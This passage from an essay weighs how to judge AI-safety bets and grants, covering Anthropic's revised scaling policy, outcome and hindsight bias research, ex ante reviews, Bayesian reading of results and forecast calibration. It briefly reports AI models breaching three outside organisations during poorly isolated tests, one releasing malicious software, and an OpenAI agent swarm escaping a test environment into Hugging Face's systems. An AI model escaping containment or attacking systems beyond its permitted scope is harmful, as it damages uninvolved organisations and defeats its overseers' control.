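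When asked how capable an AI system would have to be before he would stop building, Karnofsky said capability alone wouldn't decide it. He would want to stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve and whether other companies and governments would respond or dismiss it. This is a sensible way to make the decision but a poor test of the bet, because almost any choice to continue could satisfy it. He could make the test stricter by saying beforehand which responses from rivals or governments he would expect and how likely each one is.

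### The evidence from 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, with a new version. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

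As the critics had predicted, Anthropic gave up a safety commitment when keeping it became a serious disadvantage. A defender can answer that a pause by a company without a lead would mostly help its competitors get ahead, which is consistent with what Karnofsky had been saying for some time. That may justify the new rule, but it doesn't justify having made the earlier promise to people who relied on it when they decided to join or invest. The change also affects the model. If half of Anthropic's chances of leading involve only a narrow lead, and a narrow lead now reduces the risk by 4 points instead of 10, then leading reduces the risk by 7 points on average. The break-even chance rises from 10% to about 14%.

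In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had directly harmed outsiders. Badly configured tests had let the models break into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in the tests, and Anthropic could have avoided the breaches by isolating its models properly. The breaches count against the claim that Anthropic handles dangerous systems with unusual care. The disclosure is an example of a frontier company informing the world, but it came more than three months after the earliest incidents, and a company might disclose such breaches simply because the victims would find out.

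Then in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

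This is the best evidence so far that a company at the frontier can get its rivals to behave more safely, as Karnofsky had hoped. The rivals would probably have paid less attention to the same proposal from a small non-profit. But it also weakens another part of his defence. If OpenAI is willing to slow down when others do, the race has more in common with littering than he thought, and Anthropic may have added to a problem that the companies could have solved together earlier. OpenAI may have become willing only after the events of 2026 frightened it, though, in which case Karnofsky was right about the rivals he described in 2025.

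So far both companies have mostly made promises, and Anthropic's revised policy is a reason to trust those promises less. The pledge on evaluators is easy to turn into a prediction, though. A donor or employee could write down today the probability that outsiders will be working inside both companies a year from now, with access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish what they find.

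## Judging the decision once the result is known

Anyone who reviews a bet after it fails knows the outcome, which the people who made the bet didn't. This knowledge can distort a review in two ways. Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. For example, a reviewer may accept that the chance of failure was only 10% and still think less of the decision because it failed. Hindsight bias is believing, once you know the result, that it was more foreseeable than it was. In the same example, the reviewer may come to believe that the chance of failure was 30% all along.

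### Outcome bias

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988) told students the exact odds that each decision-maker had faced, so the result added nothing relevant to judging the decision. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. In some versions of the story the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

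Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students' ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was a success, on a scale from −3 to +3. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no, though they had shown the bias themselves, and one was unsure.

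Readers of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than they were told, so another experiment used simple gambles, such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Winning added an average of 9.9 points to the rating of a gamble, on a scale from −30 to +30. The result mattered even when someone turned the gamble down. Students gave a man who took the certain $200 a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

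The last experiment is the closest to the LessWrong argument over who should have a say in AI safety. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck contains few red ones. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let her decide again and one became less willing. When she lost both, and so had better reason to switch, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

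In the original medical experiment, each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing each participant only one version of the bypass case. They preregistered this replication, publishing their plan before collecting data, and analysed the answers of 692 of the 707 people they recruited online.

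| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the bypass (1988) | −3 to +3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses the bypass (1988) | −3 to +3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man chooses an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 (1988) | −30 to +30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician chooses the bypass (2023) | −3 to +3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses the bypass (2023) | −3 to +3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

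The gap in 2023 was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The corresponding gaps in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21. These figures are hard to compare because the design changed, but the 2023 design is closer to a real review because participants saw only one result. The replication used only one medical case. It also can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because nobody rated the decision without knowing a result.

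Unlike the students of 1988, the 2023 raters generally thought that results should count. Their average answer was above 4 in every group, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The 44 people who thought the result should not count still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. An organisation that wants its reviewers to disregard results therefore has to persuade most of them that results should not count, and results will probably still influence those who agree.

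### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias affects the probability estimates themselves. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (first published in 1975), Fischhoff (2003) gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chance of each of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, though only one had.

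Students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which didn't happen, students who knew no outcome gave 21% and those told it had happened gave 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across stories and groups. In all of them, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 11 percentage points. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

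A similar error could reverse the verdict on the hypothetical grant for safety staff. Suppose the funder was right to put the chance of harm at 10%. If the grant then does harm and a reviewer doubles the odds of harm, she will think the chance was about 18%. If she shrinks the other chances in proportion, the chance of success falls from 15% to just under 14%, and the grant's expected value falls from +0.20 to +0.09 units. That is slightly below the alternative's +0.10, so the reviewer will conclude that the funder should have seen that the grant was the worse bet.

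The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the story, the British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an email warning that the company might ignore its safety team will stand out after the company does so. Before that, it was one of many emails, some of which probably warned of things that never happened.

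Fischhoff then told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated how well they would have predicted it. In a third experiment, people overestimated how much others had known. Telling a reviewer to ignore the result is therefore not enough to prevent hindsight bias.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two later attempts that failed. More than 800 papers had featured hindsight bias by 2012, so the two failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in this experiment than on the existence of the bias.

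### Coaches who narrowly lose

People might judge more carefully when they know their subject and have something at stake. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price tested this with American professional basketball coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015). A coach learns almost the same thing about his team from a one-point win as from a one-point loss, because teams with either result have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. He should therefore respond to both results in the same way when judging his strategy.

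In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win, based on more than 20,000 games. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, reports a larger difference in the same direction, with coaches changing players after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The release adds that, according to the economists' model, hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

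Coaches even responded to luck they could observe. They have almost no influence over how well opponents shoot free throws, which nobody is allowed to block. But if the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starting players for the next game. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same overreaction to narrow losses in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

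These coaches were judging their own choices and had dozens of games each season to learn from. A foundation that has made only three large AI grants has had much less practice.

### Moral luck

Some philosophers think results should affect how much we blame people. Suppose two truck drivers both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them, and he can't stop in time. The other drives home safely. Most people would blame the first driver far more, although the drivers were equally careless and neither controlled where the child ran.

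Thomas Nagel discussed a case like this in 1976, in an exchange with Bernard Williams on what Williams called moral luck. Nagel saw a conflict between two convictions that people find hard to give up. We think people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame them for results that depend partly on chance. Ignoring luck doesn't resolve the conflict, because luck also affects people's situations and characters. If we ignored everything luck affects, there might be very little left to judge anyone for.

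Williams was more interested in how people should see their own actions. A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and we would think less of him if he shrugged off the death. Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. The painter may be able to justify the choice to himself if he becomes a great artist, but not if he fails, and he can't know in advance which will happen. Even his success may not give his family any reason to forgive him. The founders of an AI company who expect the outcome to vindicate them are in a similar position, except that the people they put at risk are strangers.

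The best reply to the problem of moral luck is that a person can owe more after a bad result without having made a worse decision. The driver who hit the child owes the family an apology and whatever help he can give, while the luckier driver owes the family nothing. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems, the company owed those organisations help with the damage, and would have owed it even if a reviewer had found the test set-up reasonable. This doesn't settle whether the unlucky driver is also more to blame. But an employer deciding who should drive tomorrow should treat the two drivers alike, because they were equally careless about their brakes.

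Baron and Hershey accept two practical reasons for making punishment depend on the harm done. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue that they were negligent. A simple rule based on harm may also set a clearer precedent for others. The first reason weakens as records improve, because a reviewer who can read what the funder knew needs such clues less. A reviewer can also learn something about the person who decided from a pattern of results across more than one case.

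### How to run an ex ante review

Suppose the foundation made the hypothetical $10 million grant, and two years later the company is ignoring its safety staff while a regulator cites their presence as a reason to cancel an inspection. The foundation could review its decision ex ante in six steps.

1. Fix the date. The review concerns the last day on which the foundation could have refused. If it paid in instalments, each payment was a separate decision with its own date.
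2. Collect what was available then. This includes the foundation's memos and emails, the contract, and anything public about the company. The reviewer leaves out everything that appeared later, including what people now remember thinking, because hindsight may have changed their memories.
3. Find dissent that people wrote down at the time. A colleague's email doubting that the company would listen is good evidence. Her statement two years later that she always had doubts is much weaker. Most large decisions attract some objection, so the reviewer also checks whether the objector gave reasons and whether anyone answered them.
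4. Have someone who doesn't know the result rate the decision. This person reads the file and writes down her own probabilities before she sees the foundation's. If she puts the chance of harm at 25% instead of 10%, the grant is worth only about +0.05 units, and the foundation has to explain the difference.
5. Ask what inquiry the foundation skipped. A call to a former member of the company's staff would have taken an hour. A six-month trial would have cost $1 million and might have come too late. The reviewer should judge each by what it seemed likely to reveal at the time and not by what it would in fact have revealed.
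6. Only then look at the outcome. By now the reviewer has written her verdict on the decision, and anyone can see if she changes it.

The fourth step is the hardest to carry out in AI safety, because the field is small and everyone hears about its failures. The foundation could change the names in the file and send it to someone in another field, such as a medical research funder. It could also mix the file with those of grants that succeeded, so that the reviewer can't infer failure from the fact that a grant is under review. The most reliable method is to have an outsider assess the file in the week of the decision, before there is a result, and seal her rating until the review. This takes a few days of her time, which is reasonable for a $10 million grant but excessive for one of $20,000.

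Foundations should also choose carefully which decisions to review. Baron and Hershey remark that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If a foundation examines only its failures, it will find skipped phone calls and unanswered emails in all of them, and it won't know whether its successes had just as many. It could instead review every grant above a certain size, or a random sample.

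Reading the reasons for a decision before rating it also seems to help. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others, who found in 2016 that people showed less outcome bias when their attention was first drawn to the decision-makers' intentions. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, so it is a second-best method for a review in which everyone already knows the result.

### What to write down beforehand

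An organisation can only judge a decision this way if it recorded certain things before it knew the result, because afterwards people will reconstruct them to fit the result. The table shows what the foundation could have written about the invented grant.

| Record | Example | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with probabilities | 15% that within two years the company fixes a dangerous flaw found by the team | The reviewer can see what odds the foundation accepted |
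| Signs of failure | The company denies the team access to unreleased models | Staff can't later reinterpret the sign as a minor setback |
| Review dates | After 6, 12 and 24 months | Nobody can put off the review until there is good news |
| The rejected alternative | $10 million for university research, worth an estimated +0.10 units | The reviewer can compare the grant with a real option |

Organisations are especially likely to leave the rejected alternative out of their records, since nobody has to manage a project that the foundation didn't fund. Without that record, a reviewer will tend to compare a disappointing grant with a perfect one, or with doing nothing. If another funder later pays for the university research, its results also provide rough evidence about what the foundation gave up.

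Each sign of failure should have a planned response. If the company denies the team access, for example, the foundation might withhold the next payment until the company allows it. The plan can change if circumstances change, but whoever changes it should record why, so that the reviewer can judge that decision too.

### How Open Philanthropy followed up its grants

Open Philanthropy originally planned to review every grant in depth and publish the results. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) explains why the organization changed its mind. Many of its grants were long shots, so following each one closely taught it little, and checking that grantees had spent the money exactly as planned had limited value. It replaced the long reviews with informal phone calls about every six months.

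After these calls, staff recorded updates (news that raised or lowered their expectations for the grant), lessons (changes in how they thought about giving), and impact (major milestones that had made the world better or worse). Davis expected lessons to be rare, because the failure of a grant with a 50% chance of working was not by itself a reason to think differently about the world.

One of the rare lessons came from a programme to help Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States. It placed 58 farmers in 2016 against a target of 150, partly because American farms were less interested than Open Philanthropy had expected. After Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, two of the farms obtained visas for 59 Haitian workers without its help. Davis acknowledged that this could mean Open Philanthropy had given up too soon, or that the programme had already succeeded and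 no longer needed the money. A reviewer who looked at the grant a year earlier or later might have judged it differently.

The successes were no easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to four groups that campaigned against battery cages, and more than 200 American companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The earliest pledges came before the funding, and Davis noted that much or all of this success might have been inevitable once they were made.

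Light check-ins suit a funder with many small bets, but they also make it easy to excuse failure, because anyone can describe a failed grant as a long shot. Open Philanthropy partly guarded against this by requiring staff who wanted to renew a grant to score their original predictions and try to answer the questions they had raised at the start. But grants that nobody wants to renew may escape this scoring, and those are the most likely to have failed. Scoring the predictions for every grant that ends would take little extra time.

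Open Philanthropy still published some longer reviews. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) covers a $1,186,000 grant to the non-profit, whose AI safety research competition funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy reviewed whether it had been able to take part in the selection as it had hoped, what difference this made, which projects its money had paid for, and what it had learned.

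It takes a lot of work to establish what would have happened without a grant. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off for funding. Its grant may have made the difference for only some of them, because the institute might have funded the others anyway by making other grants smaller. By 2017, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy also credited itself with four projects that probably wouldn't have survived the first round without Dario Amodei, who was then one of its advisers and sat on the selection panel. According to the institute, the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy claimed only a small share of the credit, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

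Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the substantial time he had spent on it. Open Philanthropy also became more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as AI safety, a lesson it could apply to the next grant.

The review candidly describes what Open Philanthropy thought of the grant two years later, but it doesn't show whether the grant was a good bet when Open Philanthropy made it. Lempel and Daniel Dewey were both assessing their own work; Dewey had helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. Both knew how the projects had gone, and the institute's staff read the review before it was published. The review also includes no probabilities from 2015 to compare with the results.

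### Forecasting your own later estimate

Nobody can observe a grant's effect on the probability of a catastrophe, but a funder can predict what she will later think the grant was worth. She will eventually find out whether that prediction was right.

Suppose the funder values the invented grant at +0.20 units today and will estimate its value again in three years. She might forecast a 20% chance that her later estimate will be +1.0, a 70% chance that it will be +0.1 and a 10% chance that it will be −0.7. The average is

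(0.2 × 1.0) + (0.7 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.7) = +0.20

Her forecasts of her later estimate have to average out to her present estimate. If they averaged +0.05, she would be expecting disappointment and should lower her estimate now. If the later estimates of thirty grants average half the original ones, she has probably been too optimistic, perhaps because of the optimizer's curse.

She can also use the forecast to judge whether a later review is worth paying for. If she is almost certain that her estimate will stay between +0.15 and +0.25, a review is unlikely to change whether she renews the grant. If her estimate could easily fall below +0.10, the review might lead her to fund the alternative instead.

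The later estimate can also be wrong. Six researchers used two methods to estimate the relative value of nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. The ranges that one researcher gave for the same grant under the two methods often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the researchers mostly agreed with one another, but they may have done so because they had shared what they knew or because they felt pressure to conform. A funder may also be tempted to adjust her later estimate to match her forecast. She can avoid this by forecasting the estimate of an independent evaluator who won't see the forecast.

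Even a perfect later estimate of a grant's value would not measure how good the decision to fund it was. A funder who gives each grant a 10% chance of turning out badly should expect about one in ten to do so.

### The business judgment rule

American courts have long faced a similar problem when shareholders sue directors over decisions that lost money. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders show otherwise, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise. The usual reasons are that judges are not business experts, that they already know the outcome, and that directors who feared being held liable for every failure would refuse risks that shareholders want them to take.

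The best-known case in which directors lost this protection involved a result that looked good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered the sale of Trans Union at $55 a share, when its shares had been trading at about $38. The board had approved the sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. Despite the high price, the court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about what the company was worth.

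Under such a rule, good paperwork can hide a bad decision. After *Van Gorkom*, company boards increasingly paid investment banks for written opinions that the price of a deal was fair. Such an opinion can inform a board, but it can also protect directors who had already made up their minds. An AI safety funder could protect herself in the same way by commissioning a report from a consultant who shares her views, or by recording an objection that nobody meant to consider.

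The rule also sets a low standard, because it exists to decide when directors should pay damages. A grant-maker can be careful enough to deserve no punishment and still not be the best person to choose the next grant. The rule also developed for complaints from shareholders, who chose to invest and can sell. People an AI company endangers never made that choice, so they have reason to demand more than an honest and reasonably informed process.

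A reviewer can look for signs that the process affected the decision. She can check whether the probabilities in the file changed after someone raised an objection, and whether the foundation commissioned its outside report before or after telling the grantee to expect the money. She can also compare many files. If a foundation has sought outside advice on forty proposals and followed its staff's first recommendation every time, either the staff's first recommendations were very good or the advice makes no difference. The blind ratings from the fourth step of the review can help her tell which.

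## What results reveal about the people who decided

An *ex ante* review can show whether a single decision was sound, but it depends on memos and emails that outsiders rarely see. They can see how an organisation's projects turned out. They can usually learn little about the people who chose a project from its result alone, but they can learn a lot from a long run of results, so it is a mistake to ignore outcomes altogether. If a funder's last hundred grants have all achieved nothing, it is hard to believe that she picks well and has been unlucky.

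### How far one result should move you

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a result is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose a funder of long shots is either a good picker, in which case 10% of her grants succeed, or a poor one, in which case 2% do. You think the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then one of her grants fails. The chance of failure was 90% if she is a good picker and 98% if she is a poor one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.92 to 1, so the probability that she is a good picker is now 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or about 48%.

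| What you observe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is a good picker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 50% |
| One failure | 0.92 | 48% |
| Twenty failures | 0.18 | 15% |
| One hit | 5 | 83% |
| Twenty failures and one hit | 0.91 | 48% |

One failed long shot is weak evidence that a funder picks badly, because good and bad pickers both fail nearly all the time. It lowers the probability that the funder is a good picker only from 50% to 48%, which is little reason to dismiss them. A success is much stronger evidence of skill, since a good picker is five times as likely to produce one.

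This takes longer when hits are rarer. If 2% of a good picker's grants are hits and 1% of a poor picker's are, twenty failures in a row only lower the chance that she is a good picker from 50% to 45%. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, concedes that a funder who expects most grants to fail will find it harder to learn from them. It rightly concludes that such funders need more humility, but they also need to collect evidence other than whether each grant was a hit.

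### Failures that count for more

Some failures are much more informative, because a competent person should rarely have them. Suppose a grant-maker says she is 90% sure that a laboratory will publish its safety tests by June, and it doesn't. If she is well calibrated, so that 90% of such claims come true, this had a 10% chance of happening. If she is overconfident and only 60% of them come true, it had a 40% chance. The failure therefore multiplies the odds that she is overconfident by four. If those odds were even before, the chance that she is overconfident rises from 50% to 80%.

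She can recover, but slowly. When one of her 90% claims comes true, the odds shift back by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, so it takes between three and four successes to make up for one failure. She put her reputation at risk by stating high confidence. A funder who had called the same prediction a long shot would have lost almost nothing when it failed.

Serious harm can be even more informative. Suppose careless grant-makers cause it with 20% of their grants and careful ones with 2%. One harmful grant then multiplies the odds that the grant-maker is careless by 10. If you started at even odds, the chance that she is careless rises to 91%. But if you had good reason to think that only one grant-maker in ten is careless, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a 53% chance. That would justify a close look at her other grants, but you would still be far from sure that she is careless.

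These ratios apply to someone who knows only the result, which is when judging by results is most justified. Baron and Hershey saw serious harm as a clue to negligence, but that clue becomes less useful as a reviewer learns how the decision was made. If the reviewer finds that the funder called former employees, read the contract and took the objections seriously, a normally careless person who did all that for this one grant would have run the same risk as a careful one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the reviewer learns almost nothing more from the harm.

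Even when a reviewer has a complete file, a pattern of results can reveal a mistake she shares with the funder. If both believe that companies usually honour promises to their safety teams, she will approve each grant that relied on such a promise. Once eight companies have broken their promises, both should revise that belief, and the reviewer should reconsider the grants she approved.

### What weakens the inference

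The calculation for twenty failures assumed that the grants were independent. If all twenty paid for ways of using a warning system that governments never built, they failed for the same reason and count as one failure. The chance that the funder is a good picker is then 48%, not 15%. Successes can also share a cause. A funder who backed twenty AI projects in 2016 and saw them all become prominent may have made one correct judgment about AI rather than twenty about individual projects.

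Counting hits also leaves out their size. Imagine one funder with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths per grant and another with a 2% chance of preventing 50,000. The second prevents 1,000 deaths per grant in expectation, twice as many as the first. But over twenty grants, the second has a 67% chance of no hits, compared with 12% for the first. Most people who compared their records would wrongly prefer the first funder.

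A hit is weaker evidence of skill when the funder chooses which grant to tell you about. A hit on a randomly chosen grant raises the chance of a good picker to 83%. Now suppose the funder has made fifty grants and will tell you about a hit if she had any. A good picker has a 99.5% chance of at least one hit in fifty, and a poor picker has a 64% chance, so hearing about one hit raises the chance that she is a good picker to only 61%. Similarly, a critic who searches fifty grants for an embarrassing one will probably find it, however good the picker was.

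A funder may also deserve little credit for a visible success. If four other foundations wanted to pay for the same research team, its breakthrough shows that the team was good, which the other foundations also recognized. It is equally a mistake to blame a funder for a disaster that would have happened without her. These mistakes don't average out over many grants, because some funders consistently choose popular projects and others choose projects that nobody else wants to fund.

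Finally, people can redefine a goal after they have missed it. Suppose a grant has five loosely stated aims, and each has a 20% chance of coming true by luck. There is a 67% chance that at least one will, and the funder can then report a success by treating that aim as the real one. If the grant was meant to change a government's policy but led to a well-attended conference instead, the funder may report the conference as the goal, and readers may never learn what the grant was for.

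### Calibration studies

Predictions that staff write down beforehand avoid some of these problems. They have a date and a clear answer, and there are many more of them than grants. Open Philanthropy's staff could attach predictions to each grant they recommended, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have people working in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 2018. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked how these had turned out. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false, and 51% of those were true.

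Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Prieto sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and found a reasonable match in most of them. Events that staff gave a 0–10% chance (6% on average) happened 12% of the time. Events in the 70–80% group happened slightly less than 70% of the time. The clear exception was the group above 90%, where only slightly more than half of the events happened.

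That last group contained eight predictions, so presumably five came true and three didn't. By the same arithmetic as before, that result is about 8 times as likely from someone whose "90% sure" claims come true 60% of the time as from someone who is well calibrated. But this was the worst of ten groups, and picking the worst after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence. Prieto later pooled all the predictions into two groups, above and below 50%, and found only weak evidence of overconfidence.

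A well-calibrated forecaster may know very little. Since about half the events happened, someone who answered 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but completely unhelpful. This shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

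Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. For a set of events of which about half happen, the score breaks down like this:

0.250 (uncertainty) + 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) = 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The highest possible score here was 0.25, and staff achieved about 15% of that. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on different questions. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by knowing their own limits, but good resolution requires researching each question, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

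The true record may be somewhat worse. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could give herself the benefit of the doubt. Nobody had scored another 487 predictions that had come due, mostly because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal. If those were no better than coin flips, with an average score of 0.25, the combined score would be 0.230.

Staff predicted distant events about as accurately as near ones. But only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead, and Prieto suspects that staff made long-range predictions only when the question looked manageable. The result may therefore be less encouraging than it looks for a field that works on long timescales.

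The study gives a donor some reason to trust Open Philanthropy's odds on whether a grantee will hire people, meet a target or earn a renewal. But a funder could have a perfect Brier score on such forecasts and still make worthless AI grants.

GiveWell has done a similar exercise with charities whose results are easier to measure. According to *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. They were slightly too optimistic about things they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about things they thought unlikely. For example, events they gave a 17% chance on average happened 25% of the time. Both funders were therefore slightly overconfident in both directions.

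GiveWell also ran into a practical problem when forecasting its own later estimates. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate for a water-treatment programme would be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then nobody had updated the estimate, because there wasn't enough new data. A funder who plans to learn this way has to schedule the later estimate and make sure the data for it will exist. More generally, GiveWell found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing.

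### The missing hit rate

Neither study measures how often long shots succeed. Peter Hurford tried to find out in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post offering $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who could answer the question. He shared the worry that people hear mainly about the strategy's successes.

Hurford and a colleague settled on a good plan. A volunteer would take the twenty largest funders of foreign aid from 1975 to 2000 and pick the five that relied most on long shots and the five that relied most on proven methods. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would choose two that looked most successful and two that looked average. Hurford and his colleague would then rank all 40 grants without knowing who had made them. This would have removed much of the bias in favour of admired foundations.

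The study produced no results. In August 2017 Hurford reported that most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that existing records usually started after 2000. Such a study would be easier today for AI safety, because the main funders are recent and publish many of their grants. Somebody would still have to judge what each grant had achieved, and the blind ranking would be harder because people in the field would recognise the projects.

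### Did the early AI bets age well?

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, looked back on its early AI grants in an interview with Semafor. He had joined more than a decade earlier to work on global health and was a bit sceptical of newer causes such as AI risk, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He now thinks those early bets have aged well, according to TNW's paraphrase in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

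Both articles cite Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, as evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

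Redwood's work is weak evidence about Coefficient Giving's judgement, although it was valuable and nobody would have been ready to do it if every funder had waited for the first serious incident. A funder that paid for a large part of a small field will probably have funded whichever organisation is asked to help, even if many of its other grants were poor. Suppose the chance of such a success was 80% if the early grants were good on the whole and 50% if they weren't. Redwood's role would then raise the chance that they were good from 50% to 62%. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, also chose the example, or at least had no reason to object to it.

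TNW cites a $36.6 million grant Redwood received in November 2025. That was a late bet on an established organisation, so it can't show that the early bets were wise. To test Berger's remark, someone would have to list every AI grant from before, say, 2020, including those that did harm, and estimate what each achieved compared with the best proposal Open Philanthropy turned down at the time.

The remark is clearly right in a narrower sense. A decade ago few philanthropists thought AI risk deserved serious money, and governments and AI companies now treat it as an urgent problem, which vindicates the choice of cause. But a funder can choose the right cause early and still spend the money badly, and some critics think she can even choose it for the wrong reasons.

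### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of having badly underestimated how soon such AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He believed that these errors had controlled its funding and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner views. He had been saying so in private and wanted to give insiders a chance to correct him.

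Yudkowsky gave two reports as examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report with a median estimate of about 30 years until transformative AI. In a later report, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that anyone with a shorter timeline or a higher risk estimate had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. Examples of staff merely discussing other opinions would not persuade him.

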